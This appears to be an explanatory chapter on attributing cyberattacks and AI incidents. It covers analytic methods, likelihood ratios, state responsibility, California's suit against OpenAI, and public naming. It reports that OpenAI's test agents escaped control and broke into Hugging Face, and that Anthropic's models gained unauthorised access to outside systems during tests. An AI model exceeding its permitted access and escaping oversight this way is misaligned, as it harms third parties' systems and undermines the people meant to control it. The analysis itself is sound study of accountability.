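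In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), five agencies still judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible, but two changed their judgments, citing reports of foreign progress in weapons research. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people affected. The other saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had deployed it. All the agencies agreed they could not rule out a foreign actor in a few cases, because they could not examine every location.

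Analysts new to the subject helped identify ways the assessment might be wrong. They came up with four possibilities: a covert operation that escaped detection, a scientific breakthrough outside Western ethical limits, important symptoms hidden among common ones, and an adversary that built a harassment device after seeing the effect of early, natural incidents. This exercise is a good way to make a residual hypothesis more specific. The last possibility fits neither side's account, because the cause would have changed partway through.

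Reasoning from "A, B or C" also assumes that all the incidents have the same cause. As Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, patients had different symptoms, and officials have said that other causes explain the vast majority of cases. Clearing foreign states in the best-documented cases, or proving that one case was an attack, would not settle what caused the rest.

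In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office's memo, which her deputy signed on 11 June according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026), said they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. It also said the agencies had limited intelligence collection to maintain a position that "relied on absence of evidence". According to New India Abroad, NIH head Jay Bhattacharya said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented his agency's study. If he is right, the medical exclusion was again weaker than it looked. House Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford welcomed the withdrawal. His interim report, *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2024), had already questioned the 2023 assessment's analytic integrity.

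These criticisms are reasons to distrust the two assessments, but they are not evidence of an attack. Treating them as evidence would be another case of reasoning by elimination, inferring a weapon because illness had been ruled out. The better evidence for a weapon is a device that the government secretly bought for more than $10 million in the last days of the Biden administration. It emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The device weakens the claim that no such weapon exists, but it doesn't show that anyone used one in Havana.

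In July the Pentagon named its investigating team after "directed energy" and announced nearly $3 million in compensation, according to DefenseScoop (2026). These decisions show that the Pentagon takes the directed-energy explanation seriously, but they aren't evidence of the cause. The dispute continued in December, when WJCT News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026) introduced a book by two CBS producers who argue that a foreign adversary used an energy weapon and that parts of the US government covered it up.

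### Heuer's method

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the best-known procedure for avoiding such mistakes. He described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. The method, usually shortened to ACH, has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with help from people who see the problem differently. Keep any that merely lack support, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts.
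2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. This includes evidence one would expect to find but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that fits them all equally well, since it can't help to choose between them.
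5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The strongest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, not the most evidence for it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

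Here is a matrix for the stolen weights, with invented evidence. "Against" means that the item would be surprising if that suspect were guilty.

| Evidence | State | Gang | Insider | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a valid staff login | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Commands arrived faster than anyone can type | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Three months later, nobody has demanded a ransom or tried to sell the weights | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
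| The intruder went straight to a folder whose name only staff and internal agents knew | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Company records show no agent running at the time | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |

Step 4 removes the first two rows because they fit every suspect. One of them is the speed of the commands, which at first seemed to point to a rogue AI. None of the remaining evidence counts against the insider, while one item counts against the state, one against the agent, and two against the gang. Step 6 shows that the insider's lead is fragile. The state would tie with the insider if the folder's name had leaked, and so would the agent if the company's records were incomplete.

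The matrix is a form of elimination, so it can fail in the same ways. It has no column for a culprit nobody has listed, and such a column would be hard to fill in. It also has no row for the starting odds. If a state's hackers had an even chance of learning the folder's name beforehand, that evidence would halve the state's 40% to 20%, which is still higher than the insider's 15%. But anyone who only counted the items against each suspect would choose the insider.

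### What the tests found

British and American government guides for analysts recommend ACH, but researchers have tested it only a few times. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts using ACH were also less likely to use the base rates, the starting odds in such a problem. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH departs from the correct probabilities in some conditions, such as when the starting odds are far from equal, as they are in most real investigations.

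*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the accuracy results from the same experiment. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate overall. Simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH training. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

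Real evidence is rarely certain, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people a task with sources of varying reliability. People using ACH again did no better than those using no technique. Karvetski and Mandel also describe a 2019 study by Whitesmith, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

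The matrix's layout may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that people showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, but not with Heuer's reverse arrangement. They also point out that working through the evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing when items depend on each other. For example, an analyst may not notice that three rows of the matrix come from the same edited log.

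These experiments used short problems rather than investigations that last months, and if trained analysts skip steps, the results reflect the method in practice more than the method done properly. The main experiments also gave people the hypotheses, so they didn't test whether step 1 helps investigators think of a missing culprit, which may be its most useful feature. Heuer also valued the matrix as an audit trail, and a written record of why investigators cleared each suspect does let others find the mistake. On the present evidence, that is a better reason to use ACH than any gain in accuracy. Investigators shouldn't read the probability of guilt off the matrix.

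### When elimination works

Elimination is sound when the list of suspects is complete and the checks are reliable. Suppose a company keeps the key that signs its software updates in a locked device that works only with one of six staff cards. Somebody has used the key to sign a malicious update. All six cardholders are equally likely at first, and investigators clear five of them. If each check would miss a guilty person one time in 100, there is about a 95% chance that the sixth cardholder's card was used. If each check would miss one time in five, that falls to 50%.

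The list must also be complete. If there is a 1% chance that someone not on the list had copied a card, the 95% falls to about 90%. Identifying the card also doesn't establish who used it, because a colleague may have borrowed it.

Access keys for AI models rarely meet this standard. Staff copy them into scripts and configuration files, several agents may share one, and thieves can use a stolen key for weeks before anyone notices. A list of everyone who was supposed to have a key therefore doesn't include everyone who could have used it. A company can reduce this problem before an incident by giving each person and agent a separate key that works only from one device, and by recording every use.

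## Weighing the evidence and setting the standard of proof

After ruling out other suspects, investigators still have to weigh the evidence against the one who remains and decide whether it is strong enough for what they want to do. A provider can suspend an account on much weaker proof than a government needs before it uses force against another country.

### Combining evidence

An indicator is strong evidence against a suspect if it is much more likely to turn up when the suspect is guilty than when somebody else is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help either way, and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. If the pieces of evidence are independent, investigators can multiply the starting odds by each ratio in turn.

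Suppose that somebody has stolen an AI company's model weights and a hundred hacking groups are equally likely to have done it. Investigators suspect one of them, Group X, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Three traces in the thief's software match Group X's earlier attacks: an encryption key (ratio 100), an odd error message (50) and a misspelt file name (20). If the three are independent, the odds become

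$$\frac{1}{99} \times 100 \times 50 \times 20 \approx 1{,}010$$

That is about 1,000 to 1 that Group X was responsible, or 99.9%.

Now suppose investigators learn that a copy of Group X's software leaked online a year ago and contains all three traces. Anyone who reused that copy would leave all three, so once investigators find the key, they should expect to find the other two whoever the thief was. Only the strongest match then counts as evidence, and the odds are 100 to 99, or about even.

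Even the ratio of 100 may now be too high, because it depends on how many other attackers use the leaked file. Let $q$ be the chance that a thief other than Group X would have used it. If Group X always leaves the three traces, their combined ratio is

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/100{,}000}$$

| Chance that another thief would use the leaked file ($q$) | Combined ratio | Probability that it was Group X |
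|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 9% |

The combined ratio can never exceed $1/q$, however many traces match. Ten more matches from the same file would add almost nothing. One modest piece of evidence from outside the file would help more. If Group X pays for 90% of its servers through a particular cryptocurrency exchange and other groups pay for 10% of theirs that way, a payment through that exchange has a ratio of 9. That would raise the odds from about even to about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

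Errors in the individual ratios matter much less than a missed connection between them. If each of the three matches were only half as strong as the investigators thought, the odds would still be 126 to 1, provided the matches were independent.

When investigators estimate how likely a trace would be if the suspect were innocent, they have to include the chance that someone planted it. The header that seemed to link the Olympic Destroyer malware to Lazarus was very unlikely to match by coincidence, but it was easy to copy.

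Researchers have measured some of these likelihood ratios. At a cut-off of 1 false alarm in 10,000, a positive result from the training-order test for copied models has a ratio of about 9,300. A conversation that matches a semantic canary has a ratio of about 64, which isn't enough to pick out one account among thousands. For most indicators, nobody has measured the ratio, so an analyst has to guess it. Analysts should still write the guess down so that colleagues can dispute it.

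Investigators should also avoid counting evidence twice. If they first suspected Group X because of the encryption key, the starting odds should be the odds before anyone found the key.

### Probability and confidence

A probability is an estimate of how likely a judgement is to be true, and a confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. I can be sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. I might also give each player a 50% chance of winning a tennis match between two strangers, but a little information about either of them could change that estimate.

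Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, keeps the two apart. It gives analysts fixed terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well analysts understand the subject. Under the directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

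Before the investigators learned of the leak, their estimate for Group X was 99.9%, but they should have had low confidence in it if they hadn't checked whether anyone else had the software. The discovery of the leak alone lowered the estimate to 50%. A good practical test of confidence is to ask how far an estimate would move if a plausible surprise turned up.

Companies often give only the confidence level. Anthropic reportedly had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign through Claude. Most readers probably took this to mean "almost certainly", but under the American standard it would describe the quality of Anthropic's evidence.

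### Writing the finding

A finding should give a separate judgement for each level of attribution. Here is how the investigators might report the invented theft after they trace the payment.

| Level | Judgement | Confidence and basis | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Almost certain (97%) that the thief sent the weights to a particular rented server | High: the company's logs and the hosting firm's logs agree | Nobody has recovered the server's disk |
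| Group | Very likely (87%) that Group X rented the server | Moderate: the payment fits, but the software matches may come from the leaked file | The exchange has not released the payer's details |
| Individuals | No judgement | None | No names or messages |
| State | Likely (61%) that a government ordered the theft | Low: Group X did about 70% of its known thefts for that government | No orders, payments or intercepted conversations |

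The percentages fall because each level depends on the one before. The investigators are 97% sure of the server, 90% sure of Group X if they have the right server, and 70% sure that the group acted for the government if they have the right group. Multiplying the three gives 61%. The report should also include the other 39%, made up of a 26% chance that Group X acted for itself and a 13% chance that somebody else was responsible, including the residual hypothesis.

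The report should also record disagreement. Suppose one analyst puts the probability that the government was involved at 35%, because Group X usually steals for money when the target is a company. Averaging this estimate with the others would lower the overall figure slightly but lose the analyst's reason. It's better to include the dissent and name the evidence that could settle it. For example, if the weights turned up for sale, the dissenter would probably be right.

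When an AI agent carried out the attack, the finding also needs a line that places the action on the scale from directly instructed to agent-started. Like the other lines, this line may have to read "no judgement".

### How much proof each response needs

Whether to act on a finding depends on what a mistake would cost in either direction. Acting against an innocent party harms it, may provoke retaliation and leaves the real culprit free while investigators look elsewhere. Doing nothing about a guilty party lets it continue, and other victims may not know to check their systems until their logs have expired. If $F$ is the cost of acting against someone innocent and $S$ is the cost of failing to act against someone guilty, acting is the better choice when the probability of guilt exceeds

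$$\frac{F}{F+S}$$

If leaving a thief online does nine times as much harm as wrongly suspending a customer for a day, a provider should suspend the account once the probability that the user is a thief passes 10%. If wrongly attacking a country is 99 times worse than failing to respond, a government should wait until the probability that the country is responsible reaches 99%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why the same evidence can justify one response and not another.

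Responses also differ in what someone has to prove.

| Response | What the evidence has to establish | How strong it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an account | That the account took part, whoever was using it | Reasonable suspicion, if the provider can quickly restore the account |
| Warning others | That the indicators come from the attack | Fairly weak, if the warning names no suspect |
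| Civil suit | That the defendant broke a legal duty and is responsible for the harm | More likely than not |
| Prosecution | That a particular person or company committed the crime, usually with a guilty state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt to convict; less to bring charges |
| Sanctions | That the target fits the legal grounds for sanctions | "Reason to believe" in the United States; a "sufficiently solid factual basis" in the EU courts |
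| Countermeasures | That a state is responsible for a breach of international law | No agreed figure, but a state that gets it wrong is itself in breach |
| Force in self-defence | That an armed attack took place, and who was behind it | Close to conclusive |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as disabling another government's servers, that a state may take to make that government stop its own unlawful conduct.

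Sanctions require less proof than one might expect given their consequences, so they are tempting when a prosecution would fail. Warnings require the least, because a company can share an attacker's IP addresses without accusing anyone. In the leaked-file case, even odds that Group X was responsible would be enough for the investigators to warn other companies, but not to accuse the group.

The International Court of Justice has set a high standard of proof for using force in response to an attack. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. It had found other mines in the area with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines at the time. The serial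 numbers were good evidence that Iran had laid the mines the Americans found, but Iraq could still have laid the one the ship hit.

### When conduct counts as a state's

Investigators may be sure who carried out an attack and still not know whether a state is legally responsible for it. *Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2019) distinguishes technical attribution, which locates an attacker, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility for a wrongful act. Legal attribution needs some technical evidence, but it also depends on the relationship between the attacker and the state. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

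Under article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its organs do, such as its army or intelligence service. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders. Investigators who show that an army unit broke into a company therefore don't need to find an order to do it. This is why Mandiant's attribution of hacking to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army mattered, even though Mandiant was unsure of the hackers' names.

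Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A UN war crimes tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the court kept its own test. Under that test, paying and protecting a hacking gang doesn't make a government responsible for everything the gang does. In the invented theft, investigators would need evidence connecting the government to the theft of these weights, and Group X's past work for the government wouldn't be enough.

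Article 11 makes a state responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it found that Iran became responsible for the continuing occupation once its leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages. Praising somebody else's attack usually falls short of adopting it. A government that kept stolen model weights and claimed the theft as its own would come much closer.

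A state may also be responsible for failing to stop an attack. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice never established who had laid them. It still held Albania responsible, because the country must have known about the minefield and did not warn the ships. This duty of due diligence could avoid many attribution problems, since a victim would only have to show that a state knew of an attack from its territory and could have acted. But governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and the version they endorsed at the UN in 2015 is a voluntary norm.

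These rules are hard to apply when a company's agent attacks someone without being told to. A private AI company is not a state organ, and Article 8 doesn't apply because the state gave no instructions. Article 11 would apply only if the government adopted the attack as its own. The victim could still claim that the government failed in its duty of due diligence, but would have to show that the government knew what was happening. On the public evidence, the United States is not responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face or for other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, so the government could hardly have known sooner. That defence would weaken if OpenAI's agents kept attacking foreign systems after officials had learned of the problem.

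If an intelligence service itself deployed the agent, the state would probably be responsible even if the agent went beyond its instructions, since articles 4 and 7 would treat the agent's conduct like an official's. The state might plead force majeure, meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control, but it can't use that excuse if it accepted the risk. The law is unsettled on whether an honest and reasonable mistake by an automated system would excuse a state that used force.

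Schnader also worried about autonomous systems on the internet with no link to any person or state. He proposed letting every state exercise jurisdiction over such systems when they hide their origins. That would let a government act against such a system, but it wouldn't identify anyone who could compensate the victims.

### California's suit against OpenAI

National courts can hold a company liable for an attack without finding that a state was behind it. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

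The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. The suit doesn't depend on a contested technical attribution, because OpenAI had already said that the agents were its own. California also doesn't need to prove that anyone ordered the attack, since it is suing over OpenAI's own decisions and statements.

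The case therefore depends largely on what OpenAI knew beforehand. California can use the company's own report, which shows that OpenAI twice caught its test agents misbehaving in the two weeks before the attack and soon resumed the tests. This is strong evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could get past their limits, but weaker evidence that it expected them to attack an outside company.

California's complaint and OpenAI's published account don't quite match on how OpenAI learned it had lost control. California says OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's August report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Internal records could settle this, but the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

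The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The gap supports the claim that OpenAI misled people, though its importance depends on how serious the undisclosed incidents were. California Attorney General Bonta's office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

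California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far higher. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, which could matter more than the penalties.

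OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The argument that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI show that it met the industry's standard, but it also suggests that the problem was foreseeable. In an earlier suit, a nonprofit also argued that OpenAI knew about the rogue agents and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

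### Liability when nobody gave the order

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems in the course of their work, OpenAI would be liable, the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in an article quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*. He pointed out that the law treats an AI agent very differently, because an agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties to break. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, add that a victim can't sue the agent, and that its autonomy makes it harder to prove intent or foresight by the people behind it.

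One response is to judge an agent's act as if a human had done it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares this to calling a king's acts lawful or unlawful even though he is immune from prosecution. The paper favors giving agents real legal duties, partly because they may be hard to compare with humans. Either approach could let courts treat an AI company somewhat like an employer, and investigators would then mainly have to prove whose agent acted and what it did.

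Criminal law requires much more. Just Security explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require proof that the accused knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main US computer crime statute requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, thinks a prosecution would probably fail. He says a company would at least have to be reckless, which he describes as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would happen. Britain may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online.

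A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this standard is hard to apply to people who use agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. It expects the standard to become easier to apply as the dangers become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and argues that deployers ought to know about such harm already, because incidents have been published. Calo similarly says that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not.

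I think Calo is right about later defendants, but he may be too generous to OpenAI. The warnings in June and July were OpenAI's own, so it didn't need a public precedent to know that its agents were misbehaving. Anthropic would have a harder time with a similar defence in future, because its models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, as *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts.

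Scholars also disagree about how a court should establish fault when it can't tell why an agent acted as it did. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the car's data. She thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying the models should bear a share. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for people's intent, its predictions as a proxy for their foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care they took. Safety design is the most convincing proxy because people chose it. The pursuit of goals is a poor proxy for intent if an agent has departed from its instructions, as OpenAI's did.

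Product liability may not help either. Ramakrishnan's comparison of several liability rules for advanced AI lists a company's internal use of its models among the cases that product liability struggles to cover, and OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

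Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants legal changes that would hold AI companies liable for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks American courts already have a suitable rule. People who blast with dynamite are strictly liable for the harm, even if they were careful, because care can't remove the danger. If courts applied this rule to advanced AI, a victim would have to prove that the company's agent caused the harm, but not what the company knew, so the disputes over OpenAI's early warnings would matter much less. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. The July attack exposed data and credentials, so Hugging Face could rely on the rule only if a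 court or state legislature extended it.

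## Deciding whether to name the culprit in public

A government can be almost certain who broke into a company and still have good reason to keep quiet, because an accusation may expose an informant or upset a negotiation. Deciding whether to publish a finding is therefore separate from reaching it. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, describe three options: tell the public, tell the culprit in private, or keep the finding inside the government, perhaps sharing it with partners. They advise governments to decide what they want to achieve by naming culprits before any intrusion happens. For each intrusion, governments would then weigh the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the political situation and what they could do next.

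### What naming is meant to achieve

| Aim | How naming could help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Network owners fix a flaw sooner if they know a state's hackers are using it | The warning arrives after the attackers have moved on |
| Friction | The attacker has to replace exposed tools and servers | The attacker loses little if the tools were already public |
| Coercion | Shame, or sanctions that follow the accusation, make attacks less worthwhile | Some attackers enjoy the publicity |
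| Norms | The accusation marks certain conduct as unacceptable | The accuser may do the same thing itself |
| Alliances | A joint statement shows that several states see the same threat | Agreeing on the wording takes time |
| Reputation | A well-known case shows an agency's skill and helps it defend its budget | The agency has a reason to pick cases that flatter it |

A statement can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another. A Dutch case that Egloff and Smeets examine was a poor way to set norms but worked fairly well as a move against Russia. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch expelled the men but said nothing publicly until 4 October, when they showed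 journalists the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

Publishing this evidence gave away almost nothing, since the Russians already knew how they had been caught. If the Dutch had learned of the operation by hacking the GRU's computers, they could hardly have published what they knew. Nothing leaked during the six months they kept quiet, so they could choose the date and coordinate with Britain. Egloff and Smeets doubt that the case helped to set norms, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) has itself penetrated deep into the United Nations' networks. The disclosure made more sense as part of a wider confrontation with Russia after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury.

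### The price of being right

The previous section's threshold for acting on a finding depends on the cost of mistakes. Publication has a further cost that the accuser pays even when the accusation is correct, because it may show the culprit how investigators caught them. Let $G$ be the benefit of naming a guilty party, $E$ the harm of naming an innocent one and $L$ the value of the sources the accuser would lose. Naming is worthwhile on average if the probability of guilt exceeds

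$$\frac{E+L}{E+G}$$

If $G$ is 10 and $E$ is 40, a government with no sources to lose should name the culprit once it is more than 80% sure. If it would lose sources worth 5, the threshold rises to 90%. If the sources are worth more than 10, it should stay silent even when it is certain, so a government that stays silent may still know who the culprit is.

The loss is not always so large. Egloff and Smeets point out that a government can learn a lot by watching an exposed group scramble to clean up. AI companies face the same trade-off. A provider that explains how it recognised a set of fraudulent accounts also tells the next buyer what to avoid. This may be why OpenAI cited "security reasons" for publishing so little about Moonshot.

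### When to speak, and with whom

An accuser who waits can collect more intelligence, but leaves other victims unwarned. Waiting also risks a security firm or a journalist publishing first, because a campaign usually has several victims. Officials who plan to prosecute have a reason to stay silent, since publicly declaring somebody guilty makes a fair trial harder. Diplomacy can favour either naming the culprit or staying silent. According to Egloff and Smeets, the United States gained leverage that sped up talks on cybersecurity when it unsealed its 2014 indictment of five Chinese army hackers during preparations for a US-China summit.

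The German think tank interface found that the states it studied attribute together in three ways, by issuing joint statements, supporting another state's accusation when it comes out, or endorsing one afterwards. Supporters don't always make their own assessment, so an accusation backed by ten governments may rest on one government's evidence. In that case, the other nine endorsements show political support but don't make the accusation more likely to be true.

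Governments disagree about how much evidence they owe the public. Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another to show enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. She notes that the United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were blocking the development of such standards. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", which leaves governments more discretion. Eichensehr's standard is more useful to a reader who has no reason to trust the accuser, and it needn't require publishing all the evidence. In a distillation case, a few payment details and addresses might be enough for other model providers to search their own records.

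### Retaliation and mistakes

Naming individuals carries particular risks. Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers* describes Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes the identities of people it believes hack for China. Joe Slowik, a former US Navy information warfare officer, worried that the wrong person could be named. Others feared that China would respond by exposing American hackers.

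Attackers sometimes target whoever exposed them, though this seems to be uncommon. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, the defence company BAE Systems found only rare cases. In one, the hacking group Charming Kitten impersonated the security firm ClearSky and one of its researchers after ClearSky published details of the group's operations.

Publicity can also help the attacker. Egloff and Smeets suggest that if Islamic State briefly knocked a British government website offline, an official denunciation would not shame the group and might persuade the public that it was more dangerous than it is. They also mention an argument that Iran expanded its online propaganda partly because the attention paid to Russia's campaigns showed that the method worked.

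### Whether attackers stop

In *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (Columbia SIPA, 2020), a team of Columbia University students tried to find out what happens to hacking groups after exposure. They built a timeline for each of eight well-known groups, covering its activity and the reports about it, then asked experts who track the groups whether their interpretation was right.

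| Group | Linked to | What followed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese army | Needed 153 days to return to normal after a security firm's 2013 report; vanished after the 2014 indictment |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | Paused after reports in 2013 and 2017; vanished after a 2018 indictment |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | Paused for about three months after a 2018 indictment |
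| APT29 | Russian intelligence | No pause, and sometimes more activity |
| APT33 | Iran | No clear effect |
| APT34 | Iran | Stopped for eight to ten weeks after a very large leak |
| APT38 (Lazarus) | North Korea | No clear effect |
| Cobalt | Criminals | No effect, since reports appeared after it had finished |

The students concluded that exposure often causes a short interruption but rarely a lasting one. They thought the Chinese groups reacted most because their government cared about its reputation, and that members of APT1 and APT10 had probably moved to other units. The study was limited to famous, heavily documented groups. It also used only public evidence, so a group that hid better after a report would look like one that had stopped.

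In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) had much better data on a narrower question. They searched a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators that two leading security firms sold to customers. If publication forces attackers to abandon their servers, the indicators should appear less often afterwards.

About 248,000 indicators turned up within 50 days of publication. For 81% of them, the last sighting came before the firm published the indicator, so customers could search old logs for it but had nothing left to block. Bouwman and colleagues compared each indicator with itself over time and found that the chance of seeing it on a given day fell by 3.2 percentage points after publication.

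Publication may not have caused that fall. For one firm, sightings peaked about 30 days before publication and were already declining by then. Only an experiment that randomly chose which indicators to publish could separate the effect of publication from a decline that would have happened anyway. The networks also belonged to governments, and attackers may have kept using the same servers against other targets. The study tests whether exposing tools hinders attackers and doesn't address the effect of shaming them.

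So far, there is little sign that public naming deters AI companies accused of distillation, though they have customers and investors and might be expected to be more sensitive to exposure than a secret army unit. Anthropic named Moonshot in February 2026, and according to OpenAI, people working on Moonshot's behalf were distilling OpenAI's models in July. Customers don't seem to have minded much either. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in which Chinese models had higher weekly use than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September.

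### Whether the public believes it

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that Americans' support for retaliation was lower when their government was less certain who had attacked. Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of invented scenarios, which varied that certainty, the kind of retaliation and the risk of escalation. In an example from Georgia Tech, Shandler's university, intelligence sources are 70% sure that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% sure that Britain did in the other.

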